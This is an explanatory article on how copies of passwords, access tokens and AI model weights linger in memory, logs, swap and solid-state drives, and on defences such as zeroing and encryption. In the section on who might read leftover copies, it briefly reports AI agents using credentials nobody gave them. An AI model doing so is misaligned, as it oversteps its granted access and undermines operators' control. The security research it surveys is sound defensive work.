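# How data left in memory, dumps and logs can expose AI model weights and agent credentials

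## How copies of secrets outlive their use

A leftover copy is a copy of sensitive data that a computer system makes or keeps as a side effect and that outlives the data's intended use. Computers routinely copy data as part of normal operation. Programs copy it from one variable to another, operating systems hold recently read files in main memory so that the next read is faster, and logging software records events so that engineers can later find out why something broke. These copies become a security problem when the data is a password, a cryptographic key or, at an AI company, the learned numbers that make up a model.

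Data lifetime is the time from a secret's first appearance in a system until its last copy is gone. To study it, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004), in *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, built a simulator that marks sensitive bytes and follows them through an entire machine to learn how long each component keeps the data accessible and where it passes the data on. Data remanence, a related term, is data that someone can still read from memory or storage after deletion, release or loss of power.

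A US government guide on the Federation of American Scientists website describes an old problem called "object reuse", in which one user gives up a piece of memory and another receives it with the old contents still there. According to the guide, people first noticed this in main memory, but it applies equally to tapes and disks. The US standards agency NIST still has a control for it, reproduced on CSF Tools' *SC-4* page, which is meant to stop earlier users' information from reaching whoever gets a shared resource next. The control is narrow, though. Its text on STIGViewer, a site that republishes security requirements, expressly excludes remanence, and the control doesn't cover a token left in a log file, because that isn't a case of reuse.

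### One token's path through a server

The following example is invented, but each step is routine. A program on a server has to download a file from a private code repository. To do this, it needs an access token, a short string that the repository accepts as proof of identity.

1. The program reads the token from a secrets store, a service that keeps credentials encrypted and hands them to authorised programs. The reply passes through buffers (temporary holding areas) in the operating system and in a networking library. On an encrypted connection the operating system's buffer holds only scrambled data, but the library has to unscramble the reply, and its buffer now contains the token in the clear. That is the first copy to stay behind.

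2. The program holds the token in memory, and the copies multiply. *Keep your memory dump shut* (2024), a study of password managers, found the same master password several times over in a single program's memory, and points to the way each assignment to a variable can create another copy. When the program has finished with a block of memory it gives the block back, usually with the contents intact, because most memory managers skip the clearing to save time, as *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024) explains. In Java the programmer may have no choice: a text string can't be overwritten, so a token stored as one stays until the language's automatic clean-up reclaims it, a weakness that *Cryptoscope* (2025) describes.

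3. The program passes the token to a tool, here a command-line downloader. The tool is a separate process with its own memory, so everything in step 2 happens again there. If the token was part of a typed command, the command history may keep the whole line on disk.

4. The download fails, and the tool prints an error message that quotes the request it attempted, token included. The message goes back to the calling program. If the caller is an AI agent (a model that works through tools such as a command line), the message also enters the agent transcript, the stored record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs.

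5. The calling program writes the error to a log. A collector forwards the log to a central store, which may index it, replicate it and back it up, each time with a separate retention period.

The last two steps are a well-known programming mistake. *CWE-532*, the entry on secrets in log files in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes a similar example, in which a banking program's database query fails and the program logs an error message containing the full query. MITRE warns that logs often give attackers an "additional, less-protected path" to information. GCVE's page *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File* lists 2,007 vulnerabilities of this type, including one in Ceph, a widely used distributed storage system that at one time wrote encryption keys to its debug log in plain text. The mistake is clearly common, although the total covers any sensitive information,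 not only credentials, and a recorded vulnerability doesn't mean that anyone exploited it.

The number of copies the token would leave depends on the software, but a comparable real case suggests that it can be large. *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) describes tracing one password typed into a web form. There were copies in buffers belonging to the operating system, the window manager and the application, and dozens more in the application's general pool of memory. Many stayed until unrelated activity happened to reuse the space, which could take days or weeks on the machines tested.

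### Three conditions for harm

Harm occurs only if a system copies a secret, the copy survives, and someone who should not have it can read it. A control can prevent harm by removing any one of these conditions.

Preventing the copy is the cleanest option when possible. MITRE's first advice on logs is not to write secrets into them. Redaction, which removes or replaces secrets in a record, also prevents the copy if it happens before the record is stored, but redacting later only shortens the time the copy exists.

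Removing a leftover copy of a secret means clearing memory on release, deleting logs on schedule, or wiping a disk before it leaves the building. For storage media, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether a copy survives therefore depends partly on who tries to read it. A well-equipped laboratory may be able to recover data that a curious colleague cannot.

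Most organisations already restrict who can read their data, using file permissions, disk encryption and the isolation of one customer's programs from another's. Chow and colleagues argue in the 2005 paper that these controls are not enough on their own, because in practice some systems will leak and some will be compromised. When that happens, the severity depends on how much sensitive data is still present.

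The records that can hold leftover secrets are also useful for diagnosing failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's system for keeping training jobs running identified 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 less obvious ones in three months. The system diagnoses failures partly from logs and from stack traces, which show what a program was doing when it stopped. Without these records, an operator would have fewer leftover copies of secrets, but a great deal of its hardware would sit idle. The realistic aim is therefore to keep the records and remove the secrets from them.

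The number of copies also matters, because one readable copy is enough to expose a secret. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a token leaves 20 copies and each has an independent 1% chance of reaching the wrong reader. The chance that at least one copy does so is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because an intruder who can read all of a machine's memory gets every copy in it at once. But the calculation shows why cleaning up most of the copies may achieve less than it seems to.

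A credential's owner can also revoke it, and a surviving copy of a revoked or expired token no longer grants access. Model weights can't be revoked and don't expire, so a copy that works today will still work in ten years.

### Weights and credentials in an AI cluster

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024) studied how to protect the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. It found that weights attract thieves because someone who has them all can run the model without gathering the computing power, data and algorithms that went into making it. The thief needs only enough hardware and the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights, and escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

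A model's weights sit in several places at once. In storage they take the form of checkpoints, files that hold the weights at one moment. When a server starts up, it reads the checkpoint into main memory and from there into accelerator memory, the memory on the GPUs or similar chips that run the model. The operating system tends to keep the file's contents in main memory afterwards. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) relied on this effect in *Breaking the Ice* when they timed the start-up of vLLM, a popular program for running models, so their checkpoint files effectively came from main memory rather than disk. A service that runs on many servers multiplies these copies, because each server usually receives and holds its own, as *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) notes.

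Other copies are deliberate. *Tangram* (2025) proposes keeping the weights of inactive models in GPU memory so that the next request needn't wait for a reload. Wan and colleagues report that each machine in a ByteDance training job saves its part of the model to its own main memory and solid-state drives, and to those of a peer machine, so that the job can restart quickly after a failure. These backups outlive their use if nothing clears them when the job ends or a faulty machine leaves the cluster.

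Credentials are spread more widely than weights. They start in a secrets store or a configuration file and are held in main memory while in use. From there they can get into log stores, where weights would rarely appear because of their size. They can also reach accelerator memory, because any credential that an agent's tool prints becomes part of the text the model processes next.

A model's weights can be billions of times larger than an access token. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly published model with 1.6 trillion parameters (learned numbers), takes up 805 GB. Split across four GPUs, the model occupies 217 GB on each, slightly more in total because some of the weights have to be on every GPU. A 100-character access token takes 100 bytes, so a whole token fits in one line of a log or a scrap of freed memory. A scrap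 of the same size from a model's weights contains a few dozen or a few hundred of the 1.6 trillion numbers. Larger fragments are harder to judge, and RAND treats it as an open question whether a thief could do anything useful with only a portion of the weights.

However, a leaked credential can also expose model weights. RAND makes this point about side channels, which leak information through things like power use or radio emissions. Many experts think these channels are too slow to carry a full set of weights, but they could carry a key that decrypts the weights or a credential that gives access to them. Likewise, a small secret left in a log may give an attacker access to a full set of weights stored elsewhere.

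### Who might read a leftover copy

An outside intruder who has broken into one machine can search its memory, files and logs for credentials that give access to others. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes finding "additional (less secure) copies", such as training checkpoints that someone kept by accident and temporary copies that a researcher forgot, which the security team may not know to guard.

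Insiders may not need to break in. Engineers read logs as part of their jobs, and a central log store is useful because many people can search it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

On shared hardware, another tenant (a different customer or another team's job) may receive memory that still holds the previous user's data. This is another case of the object-reuse problem. Chow and colleagues mention in their 2005 paper that uncleared memory can leak data between processes or between virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud providers rent out.

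When a program crashes, the system may save its memory, including any secrets in it, to a file and send that file to the software's vendor for diagnosis. The same paper gives the example of "Dr. Watson", an old Windows crash-reporting tool that could send sensitive application data this way. Even if the vendor is honest, the customer's secrets now also depend on the vendor's security.

The newest possible reader is an AI agent on the same infrastructure. An agent debugging a failed job will open logs, configuration files and earlier command output, because they usually contain the explanation. It already has legitimate access to the machine and reads far faster than a person. Whether it uses a working token it finds depends on its training, its instructions and any controls around it, and agents have already used credentials that nobody gave them.

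### Leftover, live and published secrets

Public accounts of leaks often mix leftover copies of secrets with live secrets and published secrets. A live secret is taken by an attacker from a running process that still needs it. A published secret is one that somebody put where outsiders could see it, for instance by uploading source code with a password in it.

RAND's catalogue of incidents includes NotPetya, destructive malware that took user passwords from main memory and used them to reach more machines. The tool it used is best known for taking credentials that Windows is holding for current use, so clearing freed memory would have done little against it. RAND also lists breaches at Toyota and Microsoft that followed the exposure of credentials in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted there contain an unprotected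 secret. That rate is high, but it measures publishing mistakes and can't be used to estimate how often secrets survive in memory or in internal logs.

Some cases involve both leftover copies and overly broad access. According to the 2005 paper by Chow and colleagues, when a file-transfer server on the Solaris operating system crashed, it used to save its memory to a directory that anonymous visitors could open. The saved file contained leftover copies of passwords, which were exposed because of where the file was stored. Microsoft's accidental exposure of 38 TB of confidential data in 2023 was similar. The immediate cause, according to RAND, was an access token that gave permission to more data than intended, but the data included backups of employees' workstation disks, which contained passwords and keys.

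## Secrets left in main memory

Releasing a block of memory marks it as free but leaves its contents in place. How long they stay depends on what the machine does next.

### Why releasing memory doesn't erase it

The steps below follow Chow and colleagues' 2004 account of Linux and the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use to manage their memory. The details have changed since then and vary between systems, but the sequence is much the same.

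1. A program requests a block of memory. The request goes to a memory manager, code in the program's own libraries that divides a large area called the heap into blocks. The memory manager gets the heap from the kernel, the core of the operating system, in fixed-size pages.

2. The program fills the block and copies the data onwards. In the Mozilla web browser, a password typed into a form passed through the code that draws the page, the code that handles forms and the engine that runs scripts. Some of the copying was needless. One function copied a form field's contents into a new block just to compare them with an older value.

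3. The program releases the block. The memory manager marks it as free and leaves the contents alone.

4. The memory manager hands the block out again. When this happens depends on the sizes of the program's other requests. A small block may go straight back into use if the next request is for the same size. A request for a large block can first merge the small one with its free neighbours, and if several free blocks fit equally well, the one that has been free longest goes first.

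5. The new owner writes over the old data, though often over only part of it. Programs commonly reserve at least 256 bytes for a file name, and most file names are far shorter. The rest of the block keeps its old contents. In their 2005 paper, Chow and colleagues call these surviving pieces "holes".

Ending the program doesn't erase its memory either. Linux cleared each page of a finished program's memory only when another program first used it. Clearing pages on reuse keeps one program from receiving another's data, but it doesn't limit how long the data stays in memory, where an intruder who controls the kernel can read it.

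### Tracking passwords through a simulated computer

In 2004, Chow and colleagues built a simulator that kept a flag for every byte of the simulated machine's memory. When a tester typed a password, the simulator flagged the keystrokes, then flagged the result of any instruction that used a flagged byte. This method could track many copies that a text search would have missed, because the password changed from keyboard codes to ordinary text to the window system's own codes on its way to the screen.

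The researchers ran four sets of tests:

- They logged in to Yahoo Mail with Mozilla on Linux and then closed the browser. This was the web-form password described earlier, with copies in the browser, the window system and the kernel. One of the kernel's copies was in its random number generator, which uses keystrokes as a source of randomness and kept them in a 256-entry queue until newer entries replaced them. On a busy machine that takes seconds or minutes, but on a suspended one it could take days.

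- They submitted a login form to the Apache web server, which passed it to a small script in the Perl language. The script ignored the password. Even so, after Apache had dealt with the request, complete readable copies remained in the kernel's network buffers, in Apache's input and output buffers, in the channel between the two programs, and in Perl's own buffer and strings.

- They typed an administrator's password into a command window inside the text editor Emacs. Emacs kept the password as one string, kept each character as a separate string, and held the keystrokes in a queue that replaced an entry only after about 4,096 further keyboard or mouse events. It also had a feature for reviewing recent keystrokes, which would display the password on the screen.

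- They logged in to Windows 2000 and found at least two copies of the password afterwards. Without the source code, they couldn't trace the causes. The simulator also lost track of data that a program copied by comparing it with a list of possible values, as Windows did when it converted keystrokes to text, so there may have been more copies than they found.

Small changes to the programs removed much of the flagged data. The researchers altered Mozilla to overwrite each text string when it was discarded, which halved the flagged data in the browser's memory with no noticeable slowdown. The rest came from code that copied text out of Mozilla's usual string type. The researchers also added two lines to Emacs. One cleared keyboard events after use, and the other cleared the whole of each discarded string, where the existing code had cleared only the first four or eight bytes. Once Emacs had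 run its memory clean-up, the copies in both the keyboard events and the strings were gone.

These fixes take little work once someone knows where to put them, but finding the places took a purpose-built simulator. A fix inside Mozilla or Emacs also doesn't remove the copies in the kernel.

### Weeks in memory

The 2004 tests covered seconds or minutes. For their 2005 paper, Chow and colleagues measured how freed data survived over weeks on three computers in everyday use. The Linux version of their test program filled 64 MB of memory with recognisable 20-byte stamps, released it and exited. Windows clears a program's released pages when the machine is idle, so the Windows version sent 4 MB of stamps through the kernel's network buffers instead. Both versions searched all of the machine's memory once a day for surviving stamps.

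Right after the program that filled memory with stamps exited, between 2 and 4 MB of stamps remained. After 14 days, between 23 KB and 3 MB remained, depending on the machine. The machine with the least, a Linux server, still had about 7 KB after another 14 days, enough to hold about 70 access tokens of 100 characters each. Most of these remaining stamps were in unused space at the end of memory pages. The kernel divides some pages into equal blocks that don't quite fill the page, and nothing writes to the leftover space while the page stays in use.

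These results show that ordinary activity can't be relied on to clear memory, even over a month. They come from only three machines running software from 2005, so they don't establish a typical figure for a present-day server.

### Zeroing memory at release

In their 2005 paper, Chow and colleagues proposed writing zeros over memory when a program releases it, or within a few seconds. They made this change in the memory managers that programs share, so the programs did not need to be modified. They then compared three lifetimes for data on the heap. The first is the shortest possible, from when a program first writes the data to when it last reads it. The second, with zeroing, lasts until the program releases the memory. The third, without zeroing, lasts until something overwrites the data.

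| Program | Shortest possible | With zeroing at release | Without zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla (web browser) | 11 s | 21 s | 40 s |
| Thunderbird (email) | 5 s | 10 s | 34 s |
| ls (lists files) | 1 s | 2 s | 65 s |
| ssh (remote login) | 0 s | 0 s | 7 s |
| Apache (web server) | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

*Average lifetimes to the nearest second, from the 2005 measurements by Chow and colleagues.*

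The paper's main finding is that data typically lasts 1.35 times the minimum with zeroing, and commonly 10 to 100 times the minimum when it stays in memory until overwritten. Some averages in the table fall outside these figures. Mozilla and Thunderbird kept data for about twice the minimum even with zeroing, because a graphical program keeps a page's data until the user moves on. Without zeroing, Mozilla's average was under four times the minimum. The last column counts only data that was eventually overwritten, though. Mozilla released about 94 MB of data during the test and never overwrote 14 MB of it, so data lasts longer without zeroing than the table suggests.

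The cost was low, on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4:

- Zeroing the heap slowed every tested program by less than 7%.
- Clearing the unused part of the stack, where functions keep their temporary variables, cost less than 2% when the kernel did it every five seconds. Clearing it each time a function finished generally cost 10% to 40%.
- Compiling the Linux kernel, a job that starts many short-lived programs, took 185 seconds on average instead of 183 with the kernel's own clearing switched on.

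The researchers used the modified kernel to repeat the password tests on Apache, Perl and Emacs. Each program's copies of the password disappeared from memory once the program ended.

Zeroing memory at release doesn't erase data in memory that a program never releases. The terminal program xterm wrote 8 MB during its test and released almost none of it. Some programs also take one large pool from the system and reuse pieces of it internally, and those internal releases don't go through the shared memory manager. Zeroing also doesn't erase copies that the operating system has already swapped to disk.

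The modified kernel didn't treat data from ordinary files as sensitive, because the disk already held a copy. That exemption would cover model weights that a server loads from a checkpoint file, so a similar design today would need a different rule for them.

Since version 5.3, released in 2019, Linux has had a standard option, init_on_free, that an administrator can turn on when starting the kernel to zero memory that returns to it. But when a running program releases a block of memory, the block usually goes back only to the program's own memory manager, where the kernel setting doesn't clear it. Chow and colleagues had argued for clearing memory at every layer because a server can run for months, and if only the kernel clears memory, secrets can build up inside the process until it stops.

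### Wipes that the compiler deletes

A programmer may overwrite a password just before releasing the memory that holds it, but the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may delete the overwrite. Compilers remove dead stores, which are writes to memory that nothing reads afterwards, to make programs smaller and faster. A wipe just before release is a dead store. The C standard permits its removal because the contents of memory that the program can no longer reach don't count as part of what the program does.

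Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, examined how the October 2016 stable versions of eleven well-known open-source security projects dealt with compilers removing memory wipes. They modified a compiler to report the dead stores it removed, built each project with it, and searched the reports by hand for wipes. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had a reliable way to wipe memory and used it consistently. Four projects relied on a method that could fail in at least one configuration. The other four had a reliable method, but their developers sometimes forgot to use it.

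Six of the eight projects with failing marks had deleted wipes that covered sensitive data. The other two were Libsodium and Tor. Libsodium, a cryptography library, lost no wipes, and it failed because its method breaks only under a compiler setting that its own build doesn't use. The anonymity software Tor lost four wipes, none of which covered sensitive data. Across all eleven projects, the published counts add up to 51 deleted wipes, of which 32 covered sensitive data. OpenVPN, which creates encrypted connections, lost eight, including one that should have cleared a session key.

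A deleted wipe is harmful only if an attacker can also read the memory, so none of these findings received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues cite a case where both conditions held, an OpenSSH flaw that let a malicious server read a user's private keys. It combined a bug that exposed memory with wipes that hadn't worked, and OpenSSH's developers fixed it in January 2016.

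Deleted wipes are also easy to miss. The program behaves the same without them, so ordinary tests pass, and according to Yang and colleagues the only reliable check is to inspect the compiled program by hand. Automating this check is difficult because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether removing dead stores has opened a new leak, as Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved, although checking that the removal left the program's results unchanged is comparatively easy. They therefore proposed a cautious procedure that sometimes keeps a store it could safely have removed.

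Yang and colleagues took a simpler approach, adding a compiler option that keeps any write that looks like a wipe. A write qualifies if it puts a fixed value over a fixed number of bytes in a variable that the program is about to discard. On a standard set of benchmarks, performance stayed within 1% of normal. Even turning off dead store removal entirely reduced performance by no more than 2%. At least on those benchmarks, speed is a weak argument for letting compilers delete wipes.

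Programmers can also call a clearing function that the compiler is not allowed to remove. Windows, OpenBSD and FreeBSD had one by 2017, but the one in the C standard at the time was optional and almost nobody had implemented it. The C23 edition of the standard has since added another, memset_explicit. These functions work only where programmers remember to call them. A Sourceware bug report describes a GNU C library function that fetches a user's secret key and then, under the comment "avoid leaving secret key in memory", clears it with an ordinary write that the compiler can remove.

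Even if the compiler doesn't remove a wipe, the wipe clears only the location it names. The compiled program may also keep values in the processor's registers and temporarily save them on the stack, and passing a value to another function can put another copy there. The source code doesn't mention these copies, so the programmer can't name them in a wipe.

### Languages that manage memory automatically

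In languages such as Java, Go and Python, programmers don't release memory themselves. The language's garbage collector finds data that the program can no longer reach and frees the space. How this affects data lifetime depends on the collector. Chow and colleagues note that a collector that runs periodically leaves dead data in place at least until its next run. A collector that counts the references to each piece of data can free it as soon as the count reaches zero, possibly sooner than a programmer would have.

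The Go runtime also moves data around in memory. When a function needs more stack space than it has, the runtime copies its stack to a larger one and leaves the old one behind. Much the same happens when a list outgrows its block of memory. A programmer who overwrites the current copy of a key may therefore leave earlier copies untouched.

Go 1.26, released in February 2026 (Go, 2026), added a package called runtime/secret for erasing secrets from memory. The explainer *Go feature* describes it as mainly for people who write cryptographic code. The package lets a programmer run a function in a secret mode. When the function finishes, Go erases the registers and stack that it used. Go also erases anything the function put on the heap, once the garbage collector finds that the program can't reach it any more. Morsing's description of the code change that introduced the package, *runtime/secret*,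 adds that when a stack grows in secret mode, Go clears the old one.

The protection has sizeable gaps. As of August 2026, the documentation for Go's *secret* package (2026) still describes it as experimental, and developers have to switch it on when they build a program. It works only on Linux and on two processor families. Elsewhere the function still runs but erases nothing, and a developer testing there would see no obvious sign of this. The package doesn't cover global variables, which any part of a program can use. It also has no fixed deadline for erasing heap data, which remains until the program has dropped every reference to it and the garbage collector has detected this.

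Secret mode suits short cryptographic calculations, such as agreeing on a key for one connection. An access token that a server uses all day is harder to protect this way, because the program needs to keep it available.

### Memory chips after the power goes off

Main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the machine keeps refreshing it. The contents can outlast a brief loss of power, though many people assume they vanish immediately. Chow and colleagues came across evidence of this in 2005, when test data they had written to memory turned up after a restart. Restarting without cutting the power left most of the memory intact on the machines they tested, and on one laptop model much of the test data survived 30 seconds with the power off.

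Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, in *Lest We Remember* (2008), measured how long memory keeps data after losing power, using six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, the first to lose all its data did so in about 2.5 seconds and the last in about 35 seconds on average. Data lasts much longer in cold memory. The four machines tested at about −50 °C kept at least 99.9% of their bits for a minute without power. In one module at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about −196 °C, only 0.17% of the bits had changed after an hour.

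The newer machines tended to lose data faster, which Halderman and colleagues attributed to their more densely packed memory cells. They also noted that manufacturers have a reason to make chips hold data longer, since refreshing them less often saves power. Given those opposing pressures, figures from 2008 are a poor guide to the memory in a current AI server.

Memory encryption has probably changed the risk more than chip design has. Many recent server processors can encrypt everything they write to the memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor and changes at each start-up. With this switched on, chips that lose power contain only encrypted data, so how slowly it fades hardly matters. But the processor still decrypts data for software that has permission to read it, so this basic kind of encryption does not protect old passwords left in a running program's freed memory.

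### Prompts left in the memory of model servers

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (September 2026), Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama reported similar leftover data in software that runs AI models on personal computers. They put a random marker in each prompt they sent to llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models, and searched the program's memory after it answered. When the model ran on the main processor, each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of its prompt.

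The causes would have been familiar in 2004. When a prompt outgrew its block of memory during assembly, the program copied the text to a larger block and left the old copy behind. The code that decoded the request and formatted it for the model also made temporary copies. The memory manager then kept the released blocks for reuse without clearing them.

The researchers next had twelve users send requests to the same server, one after another. Afterwards they could recover 110 copies of prompt text, which came from eleven of the twelve users. They then patched the program to clear some of the places where prompts collect. This cut the number of copies to 78 and the volume of recovered text by 69%, but they could still recover text from eleven users. The part of the patch that cleared the model's stored working state changed response times by less than 0.6%. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude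 that the hard part is finding every copy, and that clearing the known ones adds little overhead.

Running part of the model on a graphics chip didn't solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and again searched main memory. They found nine marker hits after one request and 16 after two more. In a separate test, the nine hits from the first request were still there after ten idle seconds. This isn't surprising, because the main processor prepares the prompt whether or not a graphics chip does the heavy calculation. The result may not carry over to servers that run the whole model on graphics chips, which the researchers didn't test.

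The markers stood in for private text. An access token printed by an agent's tool would probably leave copies in the same way, because it goes through the same decoding and formatting steps as the rest of the prompt. Copies from many agents' sessions could accumulate on a server that runs for weeks.

After the researchers shut the server down, they found no markers in the memory regions they examined. They warn that this doesn't prove the data was physically erased. Ending a process releases its memory, so their tool could no longer search it, but the underlying pages may keep their contents until the kernel clears or reuses them. On Linux, the init_on_free setting should remove most of this leftover data by zeroing pages when the kernel frees them.

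## Memory contents on disk: swap, hibernation, snapshots and retired drives

Clearing main memory does not erase copies already on disk. Operating systems routinely write memory to disk, even when no program requests it, and a disk keeps its contents when the power goes off.

### Four ways memory reaches a disk

Swap is disk space that an operating system uses to hold memory contents when main memory runs short. The kernel picks pages that no program has used recently, writes them to disk and gives the memory to another program. When a program needs one of those pages again, the kernel reads it back in. The kernel does not notify programs when it does this, so a program that wipes a password from memory may leave an older copy in swap.

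Hibernation saves main memory to disk so that a computer can switch off and later resume where it stopped. Windows saves it to a hibernation file, and Linux normally uses swap space.

A virtual machine snapshot records the machine's disk, and optionally its memory, at one moment so that an operator can return to that state. A saved process state does much the same for a single program, usually to pause a job or move it to another machine.

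| Route | What reaches the disk | How long it stays | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Pages that programs haven't used lately | Until the system reuses the space, which can take months or years | The machine's administrators, and anyone who obtains an unencrypted disk |
| Hibernation | Nearly all memory in use | Until something overwrites it | The same people |
| Snapshot with memory | All of the virtual machine's memory | Until someone deletes it and any backups | Administrators of the host or of the snapshot storage |
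| Saved process state | One program's memory, sometimes with its accelerator memory | Until someone deletes it | The file's owner and administrators |

Operators who take snapshots or save states usually don't intend to save the secrets in memory. A snapshot also includes freed memory that nobody has cleared.

### Swap encryption with short-lived keys

Provos (2000), in *Encrypting Virtual Memory*, examined the swap partitions of several machines at a University of Michigan research centre. They contained login passwords, passphrases for the encryption program PGP, emails, command histories and keys from ssh-agent, a program that holds remote-login keys. The passwords included Provos's current one and older ones that Provos hadn't used for months. In *Inhibiting swapping with mlock* (Provos, 2000), a message sent to OpenSSH's developers that January, Provos wrote that the data survived several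 shutdowns. Neither text gives a count of affected machines or secrets, so we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

Provos's solution was to have the kernel encrypt pages on their way to swap and decrypt them on their way back. The keys stay in a part of kernel memory that never goes to swap, so a restart makes all the old data unreadable. To get rid of data sooner than that, the design divides the swap space into sections of 512 KB:

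1. When the kernel first writes an encrypted page to a section, it creates a random 128-bit key for that section.
2. It keeps a count of the pages that need the key, adding one when it encrypts a page and subtracting one when a program no longer needs a page.
3. When the count reaches zero, the kernel deletes the key. Everything it encrypted becomes unreadable at once, without any further writing to the disk.

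The 128 pages of 4 KB in a section share one key, which the kernel keeps as long as any of those pages is in use. Provos planned to put a time limit on each key, after which the kernel would re-encrypt the remaining pages with a new one, but had not yet built this. The design therefore guaranteed only that no key would outlast a restart. It also does not protect pages whose keys still exist from an intruder who controls the running kernel.

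Provos considered two alternatives. Overwriting each page once it was no longer needed would often waste effort, because most pages stayed in swap for only a few minutes before the system could reuse the space. A thief could also prevent the overwriting by cutting the power. Putting swap on an encrypted file system would protect a stolen disk, but such file systems use permanent keys, so anyone with the key could still read old swap data.

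The slowdown from encryption depended on how heavily the machine was swapping. On a 333 MHz computer with 128 MB of memory, a test program that wrote and reread 200 MB took about 14% longer with encryption. A version that only wrote took 26% to 36% longer, because the kernel needed extra memory to hold the encrypted pages, which caused more swapping. An image-processing job took 49 seconds with or without encryption when it barely used swap, but with the largest image, encryption raised the time from 179 to 276 seconds. Provos judged the overhead tolerable. It is probably much lower now that most processors have built-in encryption instructions.

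### What current operating systems encrypt

OpenBSD's source code still contained this scheme in 2021, in the file *uvm_swap_encrypt.c* (Provos, 1999). On Apple computers, macOS encrypts swapped memory and users can't turn this off, according to Apple's *What is secure virtual memory on Mac?*

Windows protects swap, which it calls the page file, by encrypting the drive it is on. This encryption turns on automatically when someone sets up a device with a Microsoft, work or school account, but not with a local account (Microsoft's *Device Encryption in Windows*). It uses the same technology as BitLocker, the Windows drive-encryption feature, which covers the hibernation file (Microsoft's *Explore BitLocker*) and the page file (Microsoft's *BitLocker Drive Encryption Technical Overview*). This protection had at least one gap in Windows Vista through 8.1, where a full system drive could cause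 Windows to move the page file to another drive that might not be encrypted. Microsoft added a setting to prevent this.

Drive encryption has the weakness that Provos saw in encrypted file systems. The key survives a restart, so anyone who can unlock the drive can still read months-old swap. Windows can clear the page file at shutdown, but this setting was off by default in the versions that Microsoft's *Shutdown* covers, up to Windows 8.1 and Server 2012 R2. Microsoft warned that clearing could add more than 30 minutes to the shutdown of a server with a 2 GB page file, and that unplugging the machine would bypass it.

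On Linux servers, swap encryption is generally up to the administrator.

### Where memory locking fails

A program can ask the kernel to lock some of its memory, which keeps those pages out of swap. Password managers and cryptographic software use this for their most sensitive data. The Linux manual's *mlock(2)* page describes several limits:

- An unprivileged program can lock only as much memory as the administrator allows.
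- When a program starts a copy of itself, the copy doesn't inherit the locks.
- Locks don't add up. If two parts of a program lock the same page to protect different secrets, the first to unlock it makes both secrets eligible for swap.
- Suspending a laptop to disk copies its memory regardless of any locks.

Like wiping, locking protects only the copies the programmer knows about. Provos similarly objected in 2000 that using locks meant first working out which parts of memory held confidential data, then rewriting programs.

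Even kernel developers have been unsure how memory locking and hibernation interact. In a mailing-list discussion, one developer assumed that locked memory would never appear in swap storage. Hildenbrand, a kernel developer at Red Hat, replied that hibernation writes out all memory, which is different from swapping, but conceded that the objection had some merit because programs lock memory to protect secrets.

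Linux programs can now get stronger protection by creating a region of secret memory that never goes to swap and that the kernel itself can't ordinarily reach, according to the Linux manual's *memfd_secret(2)* page. The computer can't hibernate while any such region exists. The feature has been available by default since Linux 6.5, released in 2023, but programs have to be written to use it.

Locking pages in memory does not keep them out of a virtual machine snapshot. The host software copies the virtual machine's memory from outside, and locks set by a program inside it don't affect that copy. A tool that saves a process's state usually copies locked pages too, because the program will need them when it resumes.

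### Why deleted data stays on a solid-state drive

Deleting a file normally removes only the record of its location, and the contents stay on the drive until the system reuses the space. Overwriting the file before deleting it solves this problem on a magnetic hard drive, where the new data goes to the same physical place as the old, but a solid-state drive usually writes the new data somewhere else, so the old contents can remain.

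Solid-state drives use flash memory, which a drive writes in pages but can erase only in blocks, typically of 64 to 256 pages. The drive can't overwrite a used page without first erasing its whole block. When a computer changes part of a file, the drive therefore writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map to point to it. The old version stays in the flash chips until the drive erases that block, but the computer can't read it because the map no longer points to it.

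Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011), in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, wrote 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and read the chips directly. They found up to 16 old copies of some files. The drives they tested had 6% to 25% more physical storage than advertised, which leaves room for such copies. Their chip-reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost as little as $200. Anyone willing to spend that much could recover the data unless the drive had encrypted it.

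### How well erasure worked in tests

Wei and colleagues then tested ways of erasing drives. They filled each drive with recognisable patterns, applied an erasure method, and searched the chips for whatever was left.

Many drives have a built-in command to erase everything. Of the 12 drives tested, eight reported supporting the standard command. One of these encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Four others erased reliably. Two worked only if the drive's internal software had recently restarted, but correctly reported failure otherwise. The last drive reported success but erased nothing, and its file system still opened normally.

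Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still had about 1 GB of old data, or 1% of the total, after 20 passes. Strong magnetic fields, which destroy the data on hard drives, left the data intact on all seven flash chips tested.

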